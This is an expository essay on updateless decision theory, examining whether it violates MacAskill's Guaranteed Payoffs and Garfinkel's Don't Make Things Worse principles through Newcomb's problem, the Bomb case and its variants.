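# Guaranteed Payoffs and "Don't Make Things Worse" as tests of updateless decision theory

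## The decision theories and the two principles

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An agent who follows it looks for the plan that had the best prospects before she learned anything about her situation, then carries out the part of that plan that applies to her situation. This usually leads to sensible behaviour. But in a few hypothetical cases, nearly all involving someone who predicts what the agent will do, the plan calls for an act that she knows will leave her worse off than another act she could choose.

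In 2019 two writers each stated a principle under which such an act is irrational. The philosopher William MacAskill called his Guaranteed Payoffs, and Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called his Don't Make Things Worse. Both sound close to truisms, and UDT violates both. Its defenders reply that someone who follows one of the older theories, and who knows what situations she will face, would often choose to switch to another way of making decisions. How much the principles count against UDT depends on the details of the cases, which are hard to discuss without exact statements of the theories.

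### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Most theories of rational choice share one formula. An act can lead to different outcomes depending on the state of the world. The agent gives each outcome a utility, a number for how much she wants it, and the expected utility of the act is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of the state in question if she performs the act. With *a* for an act and *s* for a state:

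$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \text{ if } a)\; U(a, s)$$

The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. These probabilities have to vary with the act. Weirich's (2024) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causal Decision Theory*, describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying raises the chance of passing. There are two natural ways to make the probabilities depend on the act, corresponding to two readings of "if".

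One is to ask how likely the state is given the news that the agent has performed the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) works this way. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, where *V* is the utility of the outcome and *x* is whatever the agent has observed so far, the EDT agent picks

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{obs}=x,\ \text{act}=a)$$

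that is, the act for which the expectation on the right is greatest. The other way is to ask what the act would bring about. Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with an intervention:

$$\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\text{act}=a),\ \text{obs}=x)$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent imagines setting her act directly, adjusts everything the act influences, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. Both formulas include *x*, so followers of EDT and CDT both take account of everything they have seen before they compare their options.

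The two formulas usually agree. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. The standard example is a case that Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent stands in front of two boxes. The open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already guessed which she will do, and put the million in the closed box if and only if the guess was one-boxing. The predictor has since left.

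| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Given that the EDT agent one-boxes, the closed box is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 at this point, but give the right figure for the same sum a little later.) Given that she two-boxes, the box is 1% likely to be full, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore one-boxes. With these sums of money, she would do so as long as the predictor was right more than 50.05% of the time.

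The CDT agent reasons that the money is already either in the box or not, so nothing she does now can change *p*, her probability that it is there. One-boxing is therefore worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever *p* is and however good the predictor is, so she two-boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves the box empty, so she usually gets $1,000.

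Both sides agree that one-boxers get rich. Causal decision theorists say that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a rational agent can't be criticized because somebody has arranged to pay irrational ones. One can always build a case that does this. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", on which the right act is the one whose name comes earliest in the alphabet, and a predictor who pays only its followers. But they deny that Newcomb's predictor is like that, because she pays according to the act she expects, whatever reasoning leads the agent to it, and anybody can predictably take one box.

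### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted a theory that recommends one-boxing for a better reason than that it is good news. Their functional decision theory (FDT) treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. Two working calculators will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one correctly giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is like the other calculator. So when the FDT agent considers two-boxing, she imagines her decision procedure giving that output wherever it runs, including inside the predictor's head, and the closed box is then probably empty. Her expected payoffs are the same as the EDT agent's, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000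 for two-boxing.

The smoking lesion, a case due to Brian Skyrms, shows that FDT differs from EDT. It imagines a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. An agent who follows standard EDT gives up the pleasure of smoking, worth $1,000 to her, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke because smoking does not cause the cancer, and the FDT agent has the further reason that a lesion, unlike a predictor, contains no model of her reasoning.

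Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of what depends on the output of a decision procedure and what is merely correlated with it, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The gap is serious. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, argued that without such an account FDT is less a theory than a promise of one. Much of the dispute over the two principles can still be examined without it. In the comments under MacAskill's essay, the researcher Abram Demski described FDT as an umbrella term for a family of views and offered UDT as the more concrete member. The version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also chooses among whole policies, as UDT does, and the two theories are supposed to give the same advice in the cases to which MacAskill's and Garfinkel's principles are relevant.

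### Updateless decision theory

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. "Take an umbrella if it is raining, otherwise leave it at home" is a policy with two entries. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write it as a function π from observations to actions, and state UDT like this:

$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}_{p}(u \mid \pi^{*} = \pi)$$

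Here *u* is the agent's utility, π* is the policy she actually has, and *p* is her prior, the probabilities she held before making any of the observations in the problem. For each policy, she supposes that it is hers and uses *p* to calculate her expected utility. She then takes the action that the best policy assigns to her actual observation. That observation, the *x* in the other two formulas, does not appear in this one, and she uses it only to find her action once she has identified the best policy.

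In Dai's original 2009 version, the agent chose the best act for her present observation and left the other entries alone. This goes wrong when the entries have to match. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent who must press a red or a green button, then has her memory wiped, is told that this is her second try, and presses again. Green both times earns $10, red both times earns $5, and one of each earns nothing. If she suspects that she presses red on the other try, red is her best choice, and she may settle for $5. In 2010 Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses the whole policy at once, and she then presses green twice. The formula describes this later version.

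Readers can easily take "updateless" to mean that the agent ignores evidence, and MacAskill raised roughly this objection. Suppose someone's prior was that she prefers avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that if she ought to do what is best by her prior, she ought to order avocado, which is absurd.

Demski's reply was that UDT uses the prior to rank policies, and the best policy is to eat whatever one turns out to like. Suppose, for illustration, that a UDT agent's prior gives a 70% chance that she prefers avocado to hummus, and that she gets 10 units of utility from the sandwich she prefers and 4 from the other. Always ordering avocado is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, and always ordering hummus is worth 5.8. Learning which she prefers and ordering that is worth 10. So if she learns that she prefers hummus,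 she orders hummus, as anyone would.

Why, then, does UDT ever differ from theories on which the agent updates first? In the sandwich case the value of a policy breaks up into one piece for each observation *o*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}(u \mid \pi) = \sum_{o} p(o)\; \mathbb{E}_{p}(u \mid o,\ \pi(o))$$

What she orders after finding that she likes hummus doesn't affect how lunch goes if she likes avocado. She can therefore get the best total by choosing the best act for each observation separately, which is the same as updating on what she has seen and then choosing. The factor *p(o)* scales each observation's contribution to the total but doesn't change which act is best given that observation. The choices are no longer separate if a predictor looks at how she would respond to one observation and uses that to decide what she gets or sees in another situation. The UDT agent will then count the effects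 of her response in situations that she now knows are not hers, while the EDT and CDT agents will not.

UDT and EDT recommend the same act in the ordinary Newcomb problem. The agent sees nothing beforehand that depends on the prediction, so its policy has only one entry, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. The UDT agent one-boxes, for an expected $990,000. The two theories can differ only if the agent sees something that depends on the prediction before choosing.

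### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill published his essay in September 2019 on LessWrong, the forum where much of the work on UDT had appeared. Many people there took FDT and its relatives very seriously, but academic decision theorists did not, and hardly any of them had publicly said why. He described himself as not much of a decision theorist and the essay as sloppier than a philosophy paper, but its central principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, is quite exact. It applies in "conditions of certainty", which means that the agent knows for certain both which state the world is in and how much utility each action would give her. In those conditions, "the decision-maker should choose the action that maximises utility".

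Guaranteed Payoffs rests on the idea that expected utility theory is needed only under uncertainty, since an agent who knows all the payoffs has nothing to average. MacAskill took the principle to be "a constraint on any plausible decision theory", and CDT and EDT both satisfy it. Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to some state *s* that her acts do not influence. Every other state then drops out of the sum in the general formula, whether one reads "if" evidentially or causally. This leaves *U(a, s)*, the payoff of the act, and the agent picks the act with the largest payoff. A UDT agent uses the prior, so her sum still contains the states she has ruled out, and this leads UDT to violate the principle in the case that MacAskill built against it.

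One might object that the principle never applies because, on a common view, a careful reasoner never gives probability 1 to any claim about the world. MacAskill answered that a proposition that is part of one's evidence does get probability 1, and that very similar principles could require only near-certainty. The second answer seems right, but near-certainty is not always enough. A homeowner is nearly certain that her house will not burn down this year, and if it doesn't, her insurance premium is wasted, but it does not follow that she should cancel the policy. A workable version would have to apply only where the remaining doubt is too small, given the stakes, to change which act is best.

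### Don't Make Things Worse

Garfinkel stated his principle in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In November 2019 Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, invited questions there under the title *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, and one thread became a long argument about whether MIRI's work on decision theory addressed the questions that philosophers ask. Garfinkel, who was sympathetic to CDT, wrote that if a decision "would definitely make things worse," then "taking that decision is not rational." He called this principle very similar to MacAskill's and illustrated it with a variant of MacAskill's case.

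In "Don't Make Things Worse", "worse" most naturally means worse than some other act the agent could perform instead. It cannot mean worse than things are at present, because a person who must pay one of two fines will be worse off either way and can still choose rationally between them. If "definitely" means that the agent knows the state of the world and what each act would yield in it, Garfinkel's principle is nearly equivalent to MacAskill's, though Garfinkel's is stated as a prohibition and MacAskill's as an instruction.

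But "definitely" can be read more broadly. An agent can be sure that one act is worse than another without knowing what state she is in, as long as it is worse in every state she thinks possible and she cannot influence which state obtains. Philosophers then say that the other act dominates. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the closed box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. So the agent can be certain, before the box is opened, that one-boxing will leave her $1,000 poorer than two-boxing would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry holds that even if the predictor is infallible, the one-boxer would have done better by taking both boxes.

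On the wider reading, one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb problem is irrational, so EDT, FDT and UDT all fail the test and only CDT passes. Guaranteed Payoffs does not rule out one-boxing, because the Newcomb agent does not know whether the box is full.

Garfinkel's comments do not settle which reading he intended. In his example, the agent can see exactly what each act will do to her, which suggests the narrow reading. But he introduced the principle as a reason to favour CDT in particular, and on the narrow reading it favours EDT just as much.

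How much the principle can prove depends on which reading is used. On the wider reading, the one-boxer has to compare the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, and whether to hold it fixed is what causal decision theorists and one-boxers disagree about. An FDT agent thinks the prediction would have been different if she had two-boxed, so she considers the comparison along each column of the table irrelevant. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT has a dominance principle of its own. An argument from the wider reading will therefore persuade only those who already accept CDT. The narrow reading is much harder to dismiss, because followers of CDT and EDT agree that an agent should not violate it once the box is open, even though they disagree about what to do while the box is closed.

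### Criteria of rightness and decision procedures

It is still unclear what kind of thing the principles are meant to test. To clarify the question, MacAskill borrowed a distinction from moral philosophy between criteria of rightness and decision procedures. A criterion of rightness is a standard that settles which acts are right or rational, whether or not anyone consults it, while a decision procedure is the method a person uses to make decisions. MacAskill explained the difference with chess. The standard of success is to checkmate the other player's king first, but a player who kept only that standard in mind would lose many games. She does better to follow rules of thumb, such as opening with the king's pawn, keeping the queen back in the early moves, and valuing a rook above a bishop. Similarly, a utilitarian may hold that the right act is always the one that produces the most wellbeing,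 and also that people should live by rules such as "almost never lie".

CDT can be understood as a criterion or as a procedure. As a criterion, it is the claim that an act is rational only if it has the best expected effects. As a procedure, it consists of working out which act that is and performing it. Garfinkel thought that much of the dispute came from confusing the two, since philosophers who defend CDT usually mean the criterion and do not think that anyone should build a machine that follows the procedure. MacAskill complained that he could not tell which of the two FDT was supposed to be. Much of the case for FDT concerns how well "FDT agents" do, which is evidence about a procedure, yet Yudkowsky and Soares introduce it as "the normative principle for action", which suggests a criterion. Guaranteed Payoffs and Don't Make Things Worse are both about acts, so they test UDT as a criterion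 rather than as a procedure.

A criterion can conflict with the procedure it favours. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Newcomb's predictor will study her on Tuesday and present the boxes on Wednesday. If she can bind herself on Monday to take one box, doing so will cause the predictor to expect it. The commitment therefore has a causal expected value of $990,000, against $11,000 if she doesn't commit, so it is rational, on CDT, to become a one-boxer. But when she leaves the $1,000 behind on Wednesday, that act is irrational on CDT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents both verdicts as ones a causal decision theorist can accept.

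A criterion with this feature is called self-effacing. By its own standard, agents ought to adopt a decision procedure that sometimes produces choices that are irrational by that same standard. One cause can be limited calculating ability, as in chess, where a player who could calculate every line to the end would not need rules of thumb. The Monday agent makes no errors of calculation, but she has a reason to change because someone else will respond to how she decides, much as the friends of a too-calculating utilitarian might stop trusting him.

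Garfinkel called the principle that rules this out No Self-Effacement. Under this principle, if it was rational to commit to a procedure, then every act the procedure outputs is rational. CDT violates it, though it is disputed whether that is a defect in a criterion of rightness. UDT seems designed to satisfy it. As Demski and colleagues informally describe it, the UDT agent asks at each point which action she would have wanted to commit to if she had thought in advance that she might end up in her current situation. She should therefore have no need to bind herself beforehand.

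## The Bomb case

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill tested FDT against Guaranteed Payoffs with a case he named Bomb. An agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and has to take one. Left contains a live bomb. If she takes it, the bomb will go off and she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of the agent to predict which box the agent would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. Her predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion times (10⁻²⁴). She left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left.

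The rest of the description removes reasons for taking Left that have nothing to do with this one choice. The agent is the last person in the universe, and she knows she will never meet anyone else or face another choice that somebody has predicted, so she can't take Left to protect her reputation or to get better treatment from a later predictor. She has a happy life and wants to keep living it.

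### Why the theories disagree

Let *D* be the sum of money that would be as bad for the agent to lose as burning to death. The CDT agent treats the bomb as given, because nothing she does now can remove it. Taking Left would be as bad for her as losing *D*, and taking Right costs her $100, so she takes Right. The EDT agent also takes Right. In Newcomb's problem she one-boxes because her choice is evidence about the contents of a closed box, but here she already knows the contents, so her choice gives her no further evidence about them.

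The FDT agent imagines her decision procedure outputting "Left" wherever it runs. The predictor's simulation ran the same procedure, so in the scenario she imagines, the simulation also took Left and the predictor left the box empty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares call this kind of link subjunctive dependence. It also holds between two calculators doing the same sum. Because the bomb's presence depends on her procedure, she doesn't hold it fixed when she compares her options, even though she is looking at the bomb. She compares an empty box that costs nothing with an empty box that costs $100, and takes Left.

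MacAskill thought the recommendation to take Left was much more implausible than even the worst recommendations of CDT and EDT. If the agent is certain of the outcome of taking each box, taking Left also violates Guaranteed Payoffs and, on the narrow reading, Don't Make Things Worse.

### The comparison under the prior

A UDT agent also takes Left, and because she ranks policies using the prior, she doesn't have to imagine that the bomb is absent to reach that choice. Suppose the predictor predicted what she would do if she saw a bomb in Left, and let ε be the predictor's error rate.

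If her policy is to take Left even then, the predictor nearly always foresees this and leaves Left empty, and the agent takes it for nothing. With probability ε the predictor gets it wrong, and the agent burns. If her policy is to take Right when she sees a bomb, the predictor nearly always plants one, and the agent pays $100. With probability ε she finds Left empty and takes it. Her average losses are

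$$\text{Left policy: } \varepsilon D \qquad\qquad \text{Right policy: } (1-\varepsilon)\times \$100$$

so the Left policy is better when

$$D < \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\times \$100$$

With ε = 10⁻²⁴, the Left policy loses *D*/10²⁴ on average and the Right policy loses about $100. UDT therefore prescribes Left only if *D* is below about 10²⁶ dollars, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output.

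Hardly anyone puts such a price on their own life when deciding which risks to take. Suppose the agent would pay at most $10 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of burning to death. That prices her death at $10 million, so the Left policy costs her 10⁻¹⁷ dollars on average. At that price, the UDT agent will take Left as long as the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 times, which allows a far less accurate predictor than MacAskill's.

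A commenter under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a reply to MacAskill on LessWrong, raised the case of a reader who gives death or torture a utility of minus infinity, so that no sum of money could make up for it. For her the Left policy is infinitely bad at any error rate above zero, so UDT prescribes Right. But she would also have to refuse to cross a road to collect $100, or $100 million, and people with ordinary attitudes to risk do not have utilities like that.

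The calculation also assumes that MacAskill's description of the set-up is true, and UDT recommends Left only to an agent whose prior gives that description a probability close to 1. Suppose her prior allowed that Left might contain a bomb whatever she was disposed to do, perhaps because a sadist arranged the boxes and lied about the predictor. If her death counts as a $10 million loss, a 1 in 100,000 chance of this is enough to make the Right policy better. Any real person would have more doubt than that, so a real person who followed UDT and faced these boxes would take Right and pay the $100.

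### A fine in place of the bomb

The extreme numbers have made some defenders suspicious of the case. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), which defends a modified version of FDT, objects to thought experiments in which one payoff dwarfs the other, because the high stakes tempt people to take the safe option out of fear. It is also hard to have sound intuitions about a probability of 10⁻²⁴. Nobody has experience of risks that small, and people may round the risk up to something they can picture, or ignore it. If Bomb is persuasive only because of these effects, it should stop being persuasive with ordinary numbers.

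Suppose Left contains a $1,000 fine instead of a bomb, and the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Everything else stays the same, including the $100 charge for Right. Of a hundred agents with the Left policy, about one finds the fine and pays $1,000, and the rest pay nothing, for an average loss of $10. Of a hundred agents with the Right policy, about ninety-nine pay $100 and one pays nothing, for an average loss of $99. The UDT agent therefore takes Left, and would do so for any fine below $9,900. The CDT and EDT agents see that Left will cost them $1,000 and Right $100, so they take Right.

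A UDT agent who sees the fine knows that she is about to lose $900 unnecessarily, and her choice still violates Guaranteed Payoffs for the same reason that choosing to burn did. So the objection about tiny probabilities doesn't reconcile UDT with the principle. It does show how much of the horror of MacAskill's case comes from the bomb. Overpaying by $900 once, under a policy that saves most of its followers $100, looks like a mistake at worst, and some people will doubt that it is one. If knowingly choosing the worse payoff were as absurd as Bomb makes it look, the less painful fine version ought to look absurd too.

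A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* who argued against UDT doubted that stating both outcomes in money would solve any problem. The commenter also thought it was a poor defence of a decision theory to say that it stops giving sensible answers once life and death are involved. This objection seems right, because a UDT agent also has to choose in the original case, and the version with a fine doesn't make her choice there easier to accept.

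The fine version is also less sensitive to doubts about the set-up. Even if the agent thinks there is up to a 9% chance that the fine will be in Left whatever she is disposed to do, the Left policy still has the lower average loss.

### What the predictor was predicting

All these calculations assume that the predictor worked out how the agent would respond to seeing the bomb. MacAskill writes that the predictor simulated the agent, but doesn't specify whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left. A commenter on his essay, apparently Wei Dai, pointed out that UDT's recommendation depends on this.

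Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty box. She would take it, since it was free and safe, and the predictor would then leave the real box empty. If the real agent sees a bomb anyway, the predictor must have made a very rare mistake. Her choice on seeing the bomb could not have influenced the prediction, so she has no reason to take the box with the bomb, and UDT, like CDT and EDT, prescribes Right.

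The two readings are easiest to compare in the fine version. The agent can see either a fine in Left or nothing, so she has four possible policies. The last two columns give the average loss for each policy.

| Box she takes if she sees a fine | Box she takes if Left is empty | Loss if the simulated agent saw a fine | Loss if the simulated agent saw an empty box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | $10 | $10 |
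| Right | Left | $99 | $1 |
| Right | Right | $100 | $100 |
| Left | Right | $109 | $991 |

The best policy in the third column is to take Left whatever she sees. In the fourth column, it is to take Left unless the fine is there. Several readers have proposed this second policy as the obvious one. For example, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of a 2026 essay against FDT asked why an FDT agent could not simply take Left unless she had evidence of a bomb. She should do that if the simulated agent saw an empty box. But if the simulated agent saw a bomb, an agent who follows this policy will nearly always have to pay for Right, because the predictor will foresee her response to the bomb and plant one.

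The note can also conflict with the predictor's stated accuracy. Suppose an agent always does the opposite of what the note predicts, taking Right if it predicts Left and Left if it predicts Right. Any note that truthfully reports the prediction will then make that prediction false. A commenter under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) showed that the predictor therefore can't routinely leave truthful notes and also keep her error rate at 10⁻²⁴ with every agent. To keep that rate with this agent, she would have to leave a truthful note less than once in 10²⁴ times.

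*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests a repair. The predictor models the agent as seeing the note, and leaves both the note and the bomb if the modelled agent takes Right, or neither if she takes Left. The prediction is about what the agent would do if she saw the note, which may never happen, so an agent who would take Left despite the note doesn't make the prediction false. She receives no note unless the predictor errs.

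In July 2026 a defender of the LessWrong theories published a cleaner version of the case under the name Bomb\*. Both boxes are transparent, and the agent can see a live bomb in Left. Right contains a glitter bomb, which will cover her and her living room in glitter that takes several hours to clean up. The glitter replaces the $100 fee, which was an odd penalty for the last person in the universe, who has nobody to pay and no use for money. The predictor considered only what the agent would do if she saw a bomb in Left. He put a bomb there if he expected her to take Right, and did not if he expected her to take Left. He errs once in a trillion trillion times. There is no note, and the case doesn't depend on his having run a simulation.

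Bomb\* uses the calculation given earlier, with a few hours of cleaning in place of the $100. UDT prescribes Left unless burning to death is more than about 10²⁴ times as bad as the cleaning. Someone who thinks UDT never really prescribes burning can't attribute this prescription to the wording of the case.

### Whether the agent might be the simulation

MacAskill wrote that an FDT agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that she knows this. The simulated agent has to see whatever the real one sees, or her choice would not reliably predict the real one's. So an agent who sees a bomb can't tell whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation and takes Left, nobody burns, because the predictor will leave the real Left box empty.

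The essay compares her to someone who wakes up in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss. That person may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails, so taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. It would be pointless to ask her whether she should take it given that the coin landed tails, since she can't know that it did.

But not knowing whether she is real or simulated doesn't by itself make Left the better choice. Suppose she cares about what happens to the real agent, whether or not she is that agent, and gives probability *r* to being real. Taking Right costs $100 in either case, because a simulated agent who takes Right causes the predictor to plant the bomb, and the real agent then pays. Taking Left costs *rD* on average, which is $5 million at even odds if death is again priced at $10 million. Left is better only if *r*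 is below one in 100,000.

The right value of *r* depends on what she is likely to do. If she is the sort of agent who takes Left, the simulated agent sees a bomb but the real one almost never does, so an agent who sees a bomb is almost certainly the simulation. If she is the sort who takes Right, both see a bomb, so she is about equally likely to be either. An agent will therefore calculate that whichever box she already expects to take is best.

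Some people hope to make CDT give the same answers as FDT by adding uncertainty about simulations. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT under the assumption that agents can't tell whether a predictor is simulating them. One commenter replied that CDT and FDT must choose the same act under the paper's assumptions. In Bomb, a CDT agent would take Left, as the FDT agent does, only if she was already confident that she would take Left.

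The comment that appears to be Wei Dai's raises a more serious difficulty. Suppose the agent is strictly selfish, so that she cares only about herself, whether she is the real agent or the simulation. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she has chosen, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will burn her. Right is therefore better for her unless she is completely certain that she is the simulation.

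A UDT agent can't reason like this. Her utilities belong to entire histories of the world, and a history doesn't specify which person in it is her. UDT in effect forces her to care about her copies. According to the comment, a version of Bomb therefore works as an objection to UDT, at least as a theory for humans, who plausibly have some selfish values of this kind. The objection is weaker against UDT as a theory of how AI systems should decide, because their builders have no obvious reason to give them such values.

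Another reader objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before opening her eyes, if she could. The reply was that in this case she hasn't bound herself. Given her values, she can say that it is now rational for her to take Right, and it is hard to rebut her without finding fault with those values. The objector agreed. This is a considerable concession from people sympathetic to UDT, but it applies only to agents who think they might be the simulation and would not care about the real agent if they were.

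The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also objected to the simulation defence on grounds of self-interest, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He argued that decision theory usually assumes a self-interested agent, and that a self-interested simulation would not care what happened to someone in the real world. He added that one can stipulate that the predictor's simulation is not conscious, and since he is conscious, he knows he is not a simulation.

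A commenter under the LessWrong copy accepted that FDT becomes more or less incoherent for agents who are selfish in this way, but said that he was not one of them and would want the person outside the simulation to be happy. He rejected the argument from consciousness on the grounds that if the agent can tell that she is conscious and lets this affect her choice, she differs from the simulation in a way that matters, and the simulation will be a bad predictor. This reply overlooks the possibility that an unconscious simulation might go through the same steps, arrive at the sentence "I am conscious, so I am real," and take Right, just as the real agent does. The prediction would be accurate even though the simulation had reasoned from a false premise. The agent's consciousness can't make her choose differently from an accurate simulation.

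The simulation defence depends on an inessential detail of the story. Another commenter, under *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, proposed a predictor who analyses the agent's brain and deduces what she will do. There is then no simulated copy that she could be, but FDT still seems to prescribe Left, since the prediction still depends on her decision procedure. One could save the defence by insisting that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person must itself be conscious, but that is hard to believe when the predictor only needs to be right 99% of the time, as in the fine version. A UDT agent's calculation also doesn't include how the predictor makes the prediction.

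### How certain the payoff is

MacAskill stipulated that the agent in Bomb is certain of the payoffs, but he also thought that a version of Guaranteed Payoffs could require only near-certainty. The numbers in Bomb make near-certainty harder to use than this suggests, at least for EDT.

Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeing a bomb when the box is empty. If she takes Left, that is overwhelming evidence that the predictor foresaw Left and left the box empty. Either the predictor made a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, or she misperceived an empty box, which has a probability of 10⁻⁹. The second is a thousand trillion times more likely. So, given that she takes Left, she should expect the box to be empty, and an EDT agent therefore takes Left. With *D* at $10 million, she will take Right only if her chance of misperceiving an empty box is less than about 1 in 10¹⁹.

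A CDT agent doesn't treat her choice as evidence about the bomb, so she takes Right, provided she thought beforehand there was a reasonable chance she was someone who would. CDT and EDT therefore recommend different choices in Bomb if the agent trusts the predictor completely but allows for errors in her own eyesight. They agree only if the case stipulates that she is certain about the bomb.

The agent could also conclude that she has been misled about the predictor, which a commenter on MacAskill's essay thought was the most likely explanation. A sceptic commenting on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* made the same point, saying that if he faced a visible bomb and a story about a long-dead predictor with an incredible record, he would trust his senses over the story. An EDT agent who doubts the predictor more than her own eyes goes back to taking Right, because the bomb she sees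 in Left would kill her even if the predictor were unreliable.

This problem does not arise in the fine version, because the predictor there is wrong one time in a hundred, far more often than people misperceive what is in front of them. Even after conditioning on taking Left, an EDT agent is almost certain that the fine she sees is real, so she pays the $100. A near-certainty version of Guaranteed Payoffs therefore separates UDT from both CDT and EDT in the fine version, as MacAskill wanted, but in the original Bomb it can also separate CDT from EDT.

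### Whether there was ever a bomb

Defenders of FDT disagree about what happens to an agent who takes Left. On one account, she may well burn. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* accepts that an agent who has already seen the bomb could save her life by paying $100, but stresses that an agent who would take Left will face this situation only once in a trillion trillion, and will keep both her life and her money in the rest.

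In the LessWrong debate, another defender held that by taking Left the agent makes it true that there was never a bomb. He said her decision can't physically affect the past, but it fixes the output of every run of the same computation, including the predictor's simulation. He called this influence logical causality. A sceptic replied that the physical and logical accounts contradict each other. He asked what would physically happen if the agent was reaching for Right, as the predictor had foreseen, and a cosmic ray struck her brain and made her take Left.

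If a cosmic ray made an agent take Left when the bomb was there, she would burn. A defender of updateless decision theory can object that the cosmic ray is not part of her decision procedure, so the example doesn't show what follows from deciding on Left. But the predictor in Bomb sometimes errs, and an error can also leave an agent who decides on Left facing a bomb. In the case MacAskill described, then, the agent who takes Left burns. The claim that there was never a bomb is true of nearly everyone who would take Left on seeing one, but it is false of the agent in this case.

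The defender who said that there was never a bomb had simplified the case by assuming an infallible predictor, but that assumption changes the case completely. If the predictor can't be wrong, she plants a bomb only for agents who will take Right when they see it. An FDT agent would take Left even on seeing a bomb, so it never sees one and never burns. The Left policy therefore has an average loss of zero, however bad burning would be.

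MacAskill's objection doesn't work if the predictor is infallible, because no agent then suffers from having followed FDT. It also becomes unclear what it means to ask what would happen if the agent in front of the bomb took Left, since the description of the case already implies that she won't. Demski made this point in his comments on MacAskill's draft. Cases like Bomb need either a predictor with some failure rate, which introduces a prior, or a way to evaluate decisions that are logically impossible. MacAskill chose a predictor with a failure rate, so the agent who burns is, by the terms of the case, extremely unlucky.

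A third account treats the scene as possibly unreal. One defender, commenting under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, said that the two sides interpret the problem differently. Most readers assume that the situation in a thought experiment is really happening. People accustomed to UDT take the question to be what the agent's decision procedure would output if given these observations, which has an answer even if nobody ever makes the observations. Another commenter illustrated this with Tit for Tat, a simple program for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. If someone showed the program a record in which it had defected a hundred times while its opponent cooperated every time, it would cooperate, even though it could never have produced that record.

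This explains why so many people in the discussion misunderstood each other, but it can't remove the conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs. That principle applies to an agent who is in the situation and knows it. If the predictor is fallible, a UDT agent can be in that situation, though she almost never will be, and MacAskill asked what she should do when she is.

### How much it matters that the agent is unlucky

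If the Left-taker does burn, her defenders can only reply that this hardly ever happens. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* approvingly quotes a commenter who compared MacAskill's objection to calling people morons because they boarded a plane that crashed. The passengers should be judged by what they knew when they boarded. But the agent in Bomb sees the bomb before she chooses, which is what troubles the critics. She is more like a passenger who boards after reading a reliable report that the plane will crash. Her defenders need a further argument that her choice should still be judged by the prior, and other cases test that argument better than this one.

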